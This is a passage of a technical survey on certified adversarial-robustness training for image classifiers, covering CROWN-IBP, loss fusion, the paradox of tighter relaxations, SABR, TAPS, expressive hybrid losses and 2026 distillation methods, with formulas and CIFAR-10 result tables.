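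At 8/255, CROWN-IBP leads Gowal's published network by only one point. But Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that the published result required an additional loss on PGD attacks, which the IBP loss given earlier does not include. Without it, the same method reached only 27.09% certified accuracy (72.91% verified error) with the compute-intensive verifiers. The fairest comparison is probably with Zhang's own re-run of IBP, which CROWN-IBP beats by about four points in both clean and certified accuracy. The PGD loss added about five points of certified accuracy to Gowal's network, so on this evidence it helped at least as much as the tighter bound.

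Later papers disagree about where CROWN-IBP's figures come from. The 2/255 figures, 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, are from Zhang and colleagues. The 8/255 figures in many tables, 46.29% and 33.38%, are from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), in which Xu, Shi and colleagues trained a different network with a faster version of the method.

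### Stability and training time

Zhang and colleagues also trained 18 small and medium network designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10 to show that the gain did not depend on one carefully tuned network. They used several lengths for the ramp in ε and three settings of κ, and compared the best, median and worst results.

With κ fixed at 0, the eight medium CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 had a median certified accuracy of 49.17% with CROWN-IBP and 43.59% with IBP. At 8/255 the medians were much closer, at 28.39% and 26.77%. The worst cases differed more. With κ falling to 0.5, one medium network trained with IBP at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of about 2%, while the worst CROWN-IBP network had 23%. IBP beat CROWN-IBP in a couple of the MNIST comparisons, by roughly 0.1 points.

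The large CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours to train with CROWN-IBP on four GPUs, and 11 hours with IBP. One of the medium networks took 23 minutes with IBP, 69 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 14 hours with the method of Wong and colleagues, even with random projections. CROWN-IBP's slowdown relative to IBP is well below the theoretical factor of ten, partly because the usual schedule computes the linear bound only while ε is rising.

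### Loss fusion

That factor grows with the number of classes, so it would be 200 on TinyImageNet and 1,000 on ImageNet64. Xu and colleagues removed it with a technique they call loss fusion. For an image with K classes, the cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-m_i}$$

where m_i is the margin over class i, and the margin of the correct class over itself is 0. CROWN-IBP runs a backward pass for every margin and then puts the K results into this formula. Xu and colleagues treat S itself as the network's output. It is a single number, so one backward pass is enough, however many classes there are.

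The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose there are two wrong classes with margins 1 + x and 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a loss of at most 1.10. But the two margins cannot both be 0 for the same x. Loss fusion replaces each exponential with a straight line above it, and x cancels when the lines are added. This gives S ≤ 2.14 and a loss of at most 0.76, the true maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that, given the same limits on the margins, the fused bound is never looser than the separate one.

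On CIFAR-10, a CNN7 training epoch took 33 seconds with loss fusion, 56 without it and 22 with IBP. On TinyImageNet, the version without loss fusion ran out of memory on all four networks timed, while the version with it took about one and a half times as long as IBP on CNN7.

At 8/255, Xu and colleagues' version of CROWN-IBP beat their own IBP-trained CNN7 by 2.9 points in certified accuracy and 4.2 in clean accuracy. Their software derives linear bounds automatically for any network design, so they could also try three more elaborate networks, DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt. On CIFAR-10, all three scored one to two points lower than CNN7 in certified accuracy.

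### The loosest relaxation trains the best network

CROWN-IBP's success suggests that tighter bounds are better for training, and that only computation limits the use of even tighter ones. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training the same MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. It measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate network with standard training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

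| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

DeepZ is equivalent to the relaxation of Wong and Kolter. hBox handles affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly but replaces every unstable ReLU with an interval. The ranking is almost the reverse of what one would expect. However, it was measured at a large radius, and the paradox is much weaker at small radii. At 2/255, the method of Wong and colleagues beat IBP on networks of equal size, and CROWN-IBP did well with β fixed at 1.

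Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter one. This is because, with the weights that are best for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave a result three points lower, so the optimizer must have found worse weights even though good ones exist.

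Zhang and colleagues had already conjectured that training with linear relaxations tightens the bounds the easy way, by shrinking the weights, because the relaxations produce a much more complicated calculation than IBP does. The interval calculation in IBP is itself a ReLU network of the same depth, with the lower and upper limits as its inputs, so IBP training is close to ordinary training of a slightly unusual network. In a small MNIST experiment, the weights of one layer grew steadily under CROWN-IBP. Under the method of Wong and colleagues, they did not grow, and they began to shrink once ε reached about 0.2.

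CROWN is not strictly tighter than IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 8/255 and then verified it in three ways. Intervals certified 26.66% of the images, CROWN 17.32% and the relaxation of Wong and Kolter 8.56%. For a ReLU with an input between −1 and 3, CROWN's lower line goes down to −1, while the interval never goes below 0. Training with IBP can adapt a network to benefit from this difference, so a relaxation's tightness on ordinary networks is a poor guide to its tightness at the end of training.

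### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two properties, besides tightness, that make a relaxation suitable for training. One is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. CROWN, the CROWN-IBP bound and hBox violate this. CROWN does so because the slope of its lower line switches from 0 to 1 when u exceeds |l|.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of the jump. Take y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is at most 0. Just above 0, the slope of CROWN's lower line changes and the bound drops from 1 to nearly 0. The bound then equals w as w rises to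 1.

Suppose y is a margin, so training tries to raise the bound. At w = 0.2 the bound is 0.2 and increases with w, so a gradient step makes w larger. Lowering w by 0.2 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient at 0.2 contains no information about the other side of the jump.

The second property, sensitivity, is how far the loss departs from linear when the weights change slightly. A gradient is a linear approximation, so it is a poor guide for the optimizer if the loss is far from linear over the length of a step. DeepZ is not among the relaxations listed as discontinuous, so sensitivity has to explain its poor result. The slope u/(u − l) is one plausible source of this sensitivity, since the bounds u and l both depend on the weights of all earlier layers, and the backward pass multiplies many such slopes together.

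Lee and colleagues (2021) had given a related explanation based on smoothness, which Balauca and colleagues describe as how much the loss varies along the training path. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind this explanation assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, meaning its rate of change is bounded. The theory therefore cannot cover hBox, CROWN or the CROWN-IBP bound, because their losses have jumps.

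The account of Jovanović and colleagues covers more cases, but it does not isolate a cause, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. They tried to isolate one by modifying relaxations to repair one property at a time, but found that a repair often damaged another property. For example, holding CROWN's lower slope at 0 would remove the jump, but it would also loosen the bound for units that are active on almost all permitted images.

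### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxation alone and changed the loss. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over random weights nearby:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, unless the original loss grows extremely fast, and that it makes local minima less sharp. In the example with w, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gives a bound of about 0.44 at w = 0.2, 0.60 at 0 and 0.82 at −0.2. The gradient at 0.2 now points towards lower values of w, across the old jump.

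The exact average is impossible to compute for a real network, so two methods estimate it. PGPE uses only loss values at randomly altered weights. RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on a task much easier than CIFAR-10. DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
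| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With either form of smoothing, the methods with tighter relaxations rank higher. This is the best evidence so far that the shape of the loss causes the paradox, because the relaxations are the same in every column. But the best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP, and part of the reversal occurs because smoothing makes IBP worse.

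The amount of smoothing also matters. On one small network, σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed a bad local minimum from the DeepPoly loss, but a value ten times larger flattened the loss so much that it removed the useful minimum too. Smoothing also doesn't reduce DeepPoly's computation, which grows with the square of the network's depth. Balauca and colleagues report better results than the leading methods in many settings when all methods train the same network, but note that every leading method at the time still relied on interval bounds.

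### Better training for plain intervals

In 2021 Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, improved IBP without tightening its bounds at all. They first tackled the explosion of intervals in untrained networks. On average, a layer in which each unit has n inputs multiplies the width of the intervals by

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|w|$$

where w is a randomly chosen weight. Standard ways of choosing the initial weights keep the ordinary values in a network stable, but they do not control this number. For n = 576, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* lists a factor of 6 for Xavier initialization, the usual choice, and about 14 for the Kaiming method. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, Xavier gives 45. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average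 factor exactly 1.

Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training makes too many units inactive. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs 0, so its interval has no width. The optimizer can therefore tighten the bounds by pushing units into this state, but those units are useless for classification. Batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a stable mean and variance, counteracts this by moving the centres of the intervals towards zero. Earlier certified training had used it in only some layers, if at all. Shi and colleagues put it after every layer and added two penalties, one on intervals that widen from the input to later layers and one on an imbalance between active and inactive units. Both penalties fade out as ε reaches its final value.

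They then measured the effect of each change on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging five runs of CNN7 with 160 epochs each. Certified accuracy was 30.57% without batch normalization, 32.99% with it in every layer and 34.42% with all the changes, so batch normalization accounts for more than half of the improvement. The new initialization lowered the average to 32.37% on its own but helped in combination with the penalties. The best run had a clean accuracy of 48.94% and a certified accuracy of 34.97%, higher than CROWN-IBP had reached in 2,000 or 3,200 epochs. It took under three hours on one GPU, compared with about 58 GPU-hours for Xu and colleagues' training and about 101 for Zhang and colleagues'.

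With this short schedule, the tighter bound made results worse. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion and full batch normalization averaged 30.33%, nearly three points below plain IBP with the same normalization. Long training seems to favour CROWN-IBP again. Shi and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2021), who trained for 3,200 epochs with a modified activation function and reached 34.92% with CROWN-IBP and 32.91% with IBP.

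Later papers report 66.84% clean and 52.85% certified accuracy for the improved IBP recipe at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's 2019 figures are still 4.7 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, and later re-runs with better tuning raised its results much further.

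## Hybrid training that mixes attacks with interval bounds

IBP and CROWN-IBP both minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, which greatly reduces clean accuracy. In 2022 and 2023, researchers recovered some of that accuracy at 2/255 by training on a less strict loss, which mixes an attack with interval bounds and can fall below the true worst case. The final certificates are just as valid, because a verifier checks only the finished network, regardless of the loss used to train it. Networks trained this way are harder to verify, but the approach became practical because complete verifiers based on branch and bound had become fast enough to handle CNN7.

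### COLT and IBP-R

An early version of the idea was COLT (convex layer-wise adversarial training), which Balunovic and Vechev published in 2020. COLT trains a network in stages. In the first stage, the attack alters pixels, as in ordinary adversarial training. COLT then freezes the first layer and computes a zonotope that contains every output the layer can produce when the input changes by at most ε. While the remaining layers train, the attack can use any point inside the zonotope. Each further stage freezes one more layer, and a penalty on unstable ReLUs helps keep the zonotopes tight.

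At 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy, more than six points above CROWN-IBP on both. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) puts the training time at almost two days for a four-layer network. It also explains why COLT's networks were hard to verify. A frozen layer can no longer adapt to the relaxation, so the later layers learn to tolerate loose bounds, but no part of the network learns to tighten them. Balunovic and Vechev therefore had to verify the networks with a mixed-integer program.

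De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, got similar accuracy from a simpler method, IBP-R. It trains all layers at once on an attack and adds a penalty. The attack uses a radius well above ε, 4.2/255 for a target of 2/255, so that the network becomes robust by a comfortable margin. The penalty discourages unstable ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, it is proportional to

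$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|l|\,u$$

The penalty for each ReLU is the area of the triangle that a linear relaxation substitutes for the ReLU's graph. An input between −1 and 3 gives an area of 1.5, while an equally wide one between −0.2 and 3.8 gives 0.38. A stable ReLU adds no penalty. IBP-R computes the input bounds l and u with intervals, which takes little time. It also drops the penalty for any image on which the training attack succeeds, because the finished network is unlikely to be robust on that image.

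IBP-R averaged 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, and trained in less than a third of the time COLT needed.

### SABR

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, which keeps IBP's interval calculation but applies it to a much smaller region.

SABR starts with a PGD attack of eight steps, which searches the whole permitted region around an image x and ends on an altered image x*. The method then places a box of radius λε around x*, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Since x* is often at the edge of the permitted region, SABR first moves the centre inwards until the whole box fits:

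$$x' = \min\big(\max(x^*,\; x-(1-\lambda)\varepsilon),\; x+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon\big)$$

Finally, IBP passes the box from x′ − λε to x′ + λε through the network, and the worst-case logits go into the cross-entropy loss.

For a pixel value of 128, with ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1, an attack that moves the pixel to 130 gives a box centred at 129.8 that covers 129.6 to 130. If the attack stops at 128.5, the box is centred there and covers 128.3 to 128.7. Plain IBP would use 126 to 130 in both cases.

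SABR is the same as IBP at λ = 1, where the box fills the permitted region, and the same as adversarial training at λ = 0, where only the attacked image remains. At λ = 0.1, the box is a tenth as wide as the permitted region in each of an image's 3,072 values, so it occupies 10^−3072 of the region's volume. SABR's loss does not bound the loss outside this box. It can still be a good estimate of the worst case, because the attack places the box where the loss is high and the interval calculation overestimates the loss inside it.

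Müller and colleagues checked this on a small MNIST network whose exact worst case they could compute. Across 100 test images, SABR's estimates were generally closer to the exact value than those from full intervals or from a stronger PGD attack. But SABR's estimates were often below the exact value, so they could not serve as a certificate.

### Why a smaller box helps

Shrinking the box to a tenth of its width shrinks the output intervals by much more than a factor of ten. The extra reduction comes from the ReLUs, since an affine layer's output radii shrink only in proportion to its input radii. Suppose a ReLU's input has centre −1 and radius 2. The input interval is −3 to 1 and the output interval is 0 to 1, which has a radius of 0.5. Halving the input radius to 1 makes the input interval −2 to 0, so the output is always 0 and its radius is 0.

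Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU grows faster than its input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. They found more inactive units than active ones in trained networks, which suggests that these networks meet the condition. In networks trained with IBP or SABR, the loss computed from interval bounds grew roughly exponentially with the width of the box.

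Smaller intervals constrain the weights less, so fewer units have to become inactive. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255. The first column of figures gives the average share of ReLUs that are active on single images, and the second gives the share that interval bounds leave unstable over the whole permitted region.

| Training | Active (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 1.18 |
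| SABR | 35.9 | 3.67 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 36.5 | 65.5 |

SABR keeps almost as many units active as adversarial training does, but leaves the verifier far fewer unstable units to split. Its training loss also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than IBP's does. Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of each robust loss with the gradient of the clean loss. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR.

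The position of the box is essential. The next table shows results at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 on the first 1,000 test images.

| Centre of the box | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, moved inwards so the box fits | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| PGD attack, box allowed to stick out | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| Weaker attack with a single step | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Unaltered image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Random point | 84.1 | 28.3 |

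Without an attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. Keeping the box inside the permitted region seems to matter little, since the 0.9-point difference between the first two rows is small for a sample of 1,000 images. When Müller and colleagues replaced the intervals inside the box with CROWN-IBP's linear bound, certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7%. The paradox that tighter relaxations can train worse networks therefore appears even on very small boxes.

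SABR's published result at 2/255, 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, used λ = 0.1 and a further change called shrinking. Shrinking multiplies both limits of an unstable ReLU's output interval by 0.8, so an interval from 0 to 3 becomes 0 to 2.4. This lowers the loss further, and the loss is no longer a reliable upper bound even inside the small box.

### TAPS and STAPS

SABR shrinks the input region, but interval errors still build up through every layer. TAPS, a method by Mao and colleagues, splits the network in two and uses intervals only for the first part. These intervals give a box that contains the possible hidden values at the split. An attack then searches that box for the values that lead to the worst output from the second part.

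The interval box makes the estimate of the smallest margin too low, while the attack pushes it back up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true smallest margin on an image is 0.5 and that intervals through the whole network give −1.2. The box at the cut contains combinations of hidden values that no permitted image can produce, and the smallest margin inside it is 0.1. An attack inside the box stops short of that minimum and finds a margin of 0.4, which is close to the true value. The errors are not guaranteed to cancel on any particular image.

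COLT also ran attacks on hidden values, but it could not train the layers before and after the cut together. To train them together, TAPS must calculate how the point found by the attack would move if the edges of the box moved. In an exact calculation, the point moves only if it lies on an edge, so most gradients are zero and the rest can disappear abruptly when the point shifts slightly inward.

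Mao and colleagues replace this rule with a gradual one, the gradient connector. If a hidden value has limits z̲ and z̄ and the attack ends at ẑ, then the gradient of ẑ with respect to the lower limit is set to

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\hat z-\underline z}{c\,(\overline z-\underline z)}\right)$$

With the usual setting, c = 0.5, the lower limit's gradient falls linearly from 1 when the attack ends at that limit to 0 when it ends at the middle of the interval. The upper limit's gradient follows the same rule in reverse. For example, if the limits are 0 and 2 and the attack ends at 0.25, the lower limit gets a gradient of 0.75 and the upper limit gets 0. This is not the true gradient, but it lets ordinary training adjust both parts of the network.

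TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class. A single attack that maximises the total loss may end at a point that the network still classifies correctly, even when an attack on one margin would have found an error. TAPS then combines the lowest margin found for each class, much as IBP combines its worst-case logits.

At 2/255, TAPS had a clean accuracy of 75.09% and a certified accuracy of 61.56%, both below SABR's. Mao and colleagues then combined the two methods in STAPS, which passes SABR's small box through the first part of the network and runs the attack in the second part. STAPS reached 79.76% clean accuracy and 62.98% certified accuracy.

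TAPS trains on the product of the TAPS loss, which uses the mixed estimate, and the ordinary IBP loss, so the product is small if either factor is small. In an ablation on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network trained with the usual weighting had an adversarial accuracy of 94.01% and a certified accuracy of 93.62%, and verification took an average of 6.9 seconds per image. Trained on the TAPS loss alone, the network had a similar adversarial accuracy of 94.50%, but the verifier certified only 17.50% of images and took an average of 817 seconds per image. The figures for the TAPS loss alone come from only part of the test set because verification was so slow. These results suggest that a good estimate of the worst case can produce a network that resists attacks, but that training still needs an interval term to keep the network simple enough to verify.

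### Expressive losses

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) asked whether any of this machinery was necessary. They proposed that a good hybrid loss mainly needs one adjustable parameter that moves it all the way from the attack loss to the interval loss.

Write L_adv for the loss on the attacked image x_adv, and L_ver for the loss computed from the interval bounds. A family of losses L_α is expressive if

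$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \le L_\alpha \le L_{\mathrm{ver}} \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

and if L_α rises continuously with α, from L_adv at α = 0 to L_ver at α = 1. The true worst-case loss also lies between these two ends, so some value of α matches it on any given image. The definition does not require training to use that value.

The simplest example is MTL-IBP, a weighted sum of the two losses:

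$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{ver}}$$

The letters stand for multi-task learning, because the formula treats resistance to attacks and verifiability as two separate tasks. CC-IBP, named after convex combinations, averages the margins before computing the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CC}} = L\big(-[(1-\alpha)\,z(x_{\mathrm{adv}},y) + \alpha\,\underline z(x,y)],\,y\big)$$

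Here z(x_adv, y) contains the margins on the attacked image and z̲(x, y) their interval lower bounds. In a third version, Exp-IBP, the weights are exponents:

$$L_{\mathrm{Exp}} = L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\mathrm{ver}}^{\,\alpha}$$

In the invented two-class example from the start, the attack margin is 0.9 (a loss of 0.34), the interval bound is −1.2 (a loss of 1.46) and the true worst-case loss is 0.47. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the losses, 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 1.46 = 0.45. CC-IBP first averages the margins to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1.2) = 0.69, which gives a loss of 0.41.

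| Loss | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| CC-IBP | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.39 | 0.71 |

All three losses are below the true value at the smaller weight and above it at the larger one. The MTL-IBP loss is the highest in both columns, and De Palma and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy it is never lower than the other two at the same α.

MTL-IBP and CC-IBP differ more on images where the network resists the attack by a wide margin. If the attack margin in the example were 10 instead of 0.9, CC-IBP with α = 0.1 would have an averaged margin of 8.88 and a loss of about 0.0001. MTL-IBP would still have a loss of 0.15, nearly all of it from the interval term. CC-IBP therefore does little to tighten the bounds on such images, while MTL-IBP continues to tighten them.

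SABR belongs to the same family, with λ in place of α. In the earlier pixel example, where the attack moves a value of 128 to 130, the box covers 129.6 to 130 at λ = 0.1, 128 to 130 at λ = 0.5 and 126 to 130 at λ = 1. Each box contains all the smaller ones. A larger box can only lower the interval bounds on the margins, so the loss rises continuously with λ.

The ingredients all came from earlier work. Gowal and colleagues had mixed the interval loss with the loss on unaltered images in 2018. Fan and Li (2021) had tried MTL-IBP's weighted sum, but only with equal weights and as a baseline for a more elaborate method, AdvIBP. AdvIBP reached 59.39% clean and 48.34% certified accuracy at 2/255. At that radius, De Palma and colleagues give the interval loss a weight of only 0.004. They attribute their better results to tuning this weight and to using the initialization and penalties of Shi and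 colleagues.

The interval loss still matters at a weight of 0.004. If the interval bound on a margin is −100, the interval loss is about 100 and adds 0.4 to the total loss, which is more than the attack loss in the example above.

### Results at 2/255

The table gives the original CIFAR-10 results in percent. MN-BaB and OVAL are both complete verifiers based on branch and bound.

| Method | Year | Clean | Certified | Verifier |
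|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2019 | 71.52 | 53.97 | CROWN-IBP bound |
| COLT | 2020 | 78.4 | 60.5 | Mixed-integer program |
| IBP-R | 2022 | 78.19 | 61.97 | OVAL |
| SABR | 2022 | 79.24 | 62.84 | MN-BaB |
| TAPS | 2023 | 75.09 | 61.56 | MN-BaB |
| STAPS | 2023 | 79.76 | 62.98 | MN-BaB |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | 80.11 | 63.24 | OVAL |
| CC-IBP | 2023 | 80.09 | 63.78 | OVAL |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 80.61 | 61.65 | OVAL |

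COLT brought the largest improvement. The standard CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained for CTBench has a clean accuracy of 91.27%. Relative to that network, the full gap was 37.3 points for CROWN-IBP, 30.8 for COLT and 27.5 for CC-IBP. The clean-accuracy gaps for the same three methods were 19.8, 12.9 and 11.2 points. The methods of 2022 and 2023 therefore improved on COLT by about three points of certified accuracy and less than two of clean accuracy.

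They did make such results much easier to obtain. De Palma and colleagues list training times of about 39 hours each for COLT and STAPS, and 5 hours for MTL-IBP, although on different hardware. SABR took about 7 hours on a single GPU.

The differences among the newest methods are small enough that chance or tuning could explain some of them. When De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP four times at the larger radius of 8/255, its certified accuracy varied by 0.6 points, while SABR and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.4 points in the table. They also tuned their settings on the test images, which they describe as seemingly standard practice but which can inflate the published figures.

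The inflation seems to have been small. In a separate experiment, they held back a fifth of the training images and used those to choose α. The resulting CC-IBP network had 79.95% clean and 63.70% certified accuracy on the test set, almost the same as in the table. But this checks only the choice of α, because the other settings still came from the original tuning.

At 2/255, De Palma's team trained networks with losses that are not guaranteed to satisfy the definition of expressivity. They ran the training attack at IBP-R's larger radius of 4.2/255 but computed the interval bounds at 2/255, so the attacked image can lie outside the permitted region. Its loss may then exceed the true worst-case loss within the region, or even the interval loss. The larger attack radius was meant to have a similar effect to SABR's shrinking, which also makes the attack count for more in the loss.

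The attack is essential at this radius, as it was for SABR. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the unaltered one and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80% for CC-IBP and from 63.24% to 36.09% for MTL-IBP. A single-step attack gave nearly the same certified accuracy as the usual eight-step one (62.94% for CC-IBP and 62.67% for MTL-IBP) and cut training time from about five hours to three.

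### How much depends on branch and bound

De Palma and colleagues verified each network in three ways. The weakest method used interval bounds alone. The second took the better of the interval and CROWN bounds for each image, without splitting any ReLUs. The third ran full branch and bound, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at 2/255.

| Training | Intervals | Intervals or CROWN | Branch and bound |
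|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.00 | 47.87 | 61.65 |

Only branch and bound can prove 11.9 of MTL-IBP's 63.2 points of certified accuracy, nearly a fifth. Without it, all three methods would have lower certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP had in 2019 with its own incomplete bound, though their clean accuracy would still be much higher. At 8/255, branch and bound adds only about one point.

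The published results for the earlier methods came from weaker verifiers, so the table exaggerates the improvement in training. Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on a published CROWN-IBP network and certified 58.19% of the test images, up from 53.97% in the original publication. (The network's clean accuracy was slightly below the reported figure, so the match is not exact.) In the same comparison, MN-BaB certified 61.02% for COLT and 62.57% for SABR. This puts SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy at 4.4 points, about half of the 8.9 points in the original publications. A stronger verifier could not eliminate the remaining lead, because the CROWN-IBP network's adversarial accuracy, which is an upper limit on its certified accuracy, was only 59.58%.

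The choice of verifier also changes which training settings look best. Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1, where λ = 1 is plain IBP. As λ fell from 1, clean and adversarial accuracy rose. Certified accuracy dropped quickly when measured with intervals, but with MN-BaB it first rose along with the networks' general accuracy and fell only once λ became too small. To a researcher with only an interval verifier, λ = 1 would have looked best.

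Mao and colleagues found the same when they varied where TAPS splits the network between interval bounds and the attack. At 2/255, leaving more layers to the attack raised clean and adversarial accuracy, but certified accuracy rose only when they verified with MN-BaB. Interval and CROWN-IBP bounds soon failed as the attack covered more layers. This may help explain why hybrid losses did not replace IBP earlier, even though most of their components were available in 2018.

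### Whether a closer estimate of the worst case helps

SABR and TAPS are both based on the idea that training improves when the loss is closer to the true worst case, but the evidence for this is mixed. On a small MNIST network, Mao and colleagues found that SABR's average error in approximating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and that TAPS reduced it by a further factor of five. TAPS also had the highest accuracy on that network, followed by SABR and then IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS had lower clean and certified accuracy than SABR.

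De Palma and colleagues tested the idea on held-out images. Computing the exact worst-case loss is infeasible for CNN7, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 images and used the resulting loss as a substitute. They chose α in two ways, either to minimise the sum of the clean loss and this substitute, or to match the training loss to the substitute as closely as possible.

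Under the first rule, α was 0.01 and CC-IBP reached 79.95% clean and 63.70% certified accuracy at 2/255. Under the second, α was 0.003 and the accuracies were 81.93% and 61.12%. SABR showed the same pattern, with 79.69% and 63.33% under the first rule and 81.48% and 60.01% under the second. At this radius, somewhat overestimating the worst case therefore gave higher certified accuracy than estimating it most closely, presumably because the extra weight on the interval term makes the network easier to verify.

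This is evidence against choosing α by closeness to the worst case, but the second rule did not produce bad networks. For CC-IBP, it lowered certified accuracy by about 2.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points, a tradeoff some users might prefer.

The same experiment supports the claim that the exact form of the loss matters little. With α chosen by the first rule, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR were within 0.7 points of each other in clean accuracy and 0.4 in certified accuracy. SABR did well even when De Palma's team enlarged its attack region to 4.2/255, where its small box may lie entirely outside the permitted region and so miss the true worst case.

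De Palma et al. go further and call expressivity essential, but their results do not establish this. IBP-R does not meet the definition of expressivity, because no setting makes its loss equal to the interval loss, yet its certified accuracy is slightly higher than that of Exp-IBP, which does meet it. At 2/255, Exp-IBP also gave good results only for α close to 0.1. An expressive loss allows a search over the whole range between attacks and intervals, but finding the right point takes many rounds of training and slow verification.

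## Learning from adversarially trained teachers, 2026

Networks trained with the hybrid losses of 2022 and 2023 are still much less accurate on ordinary images than adversarially trained ones. Two methods from 2026 try to narrow this gap through knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another that is already trained (the teacher). Both use an adversarially trained teacher, even though a verifier can prove almost nothing about it. The student's loss penalises differences from the teacher's output probabilities or internal values, and usually also errors on the labels.

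### CC-Dist

De Palma published CC-Dist in February 2026. It adds a distillation term to CC-IBP, the hybrid loss that averages the margins under attack with their interval bounds. The teacher and student are both CNN7 networks, and the student is trained to match the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. CNN7 has 512 of these features on CIFAR-10.

Ideally, the student's features h would stay close to the teacher's features hᵗ for every permitted version x′ of an image x. The quantity to minimise would then be

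$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|h(x')-h^t(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The teacher sees only the unaltered image. This maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case classification loss, so CC-Dist approximates it in the same way as CC-IBP. An attack gives the student's features on one altered image, h(x_adv), and IBP gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature. CC-Dist blends them:

$$\underline h_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline h(x),\qquad \overline h_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\overline h(x)$$

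For each feature i, the penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to whichever blended limit is further away. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}}=L_{\mathrm{CC}}(\alpha)+\beta\sum_i\max\Big\{\big(\underline h_{\alpha,i}-h^t_i\big)^2,\;\big(\overline h_{\alpha,i}-h^t_i\big)^2\Big\}$$

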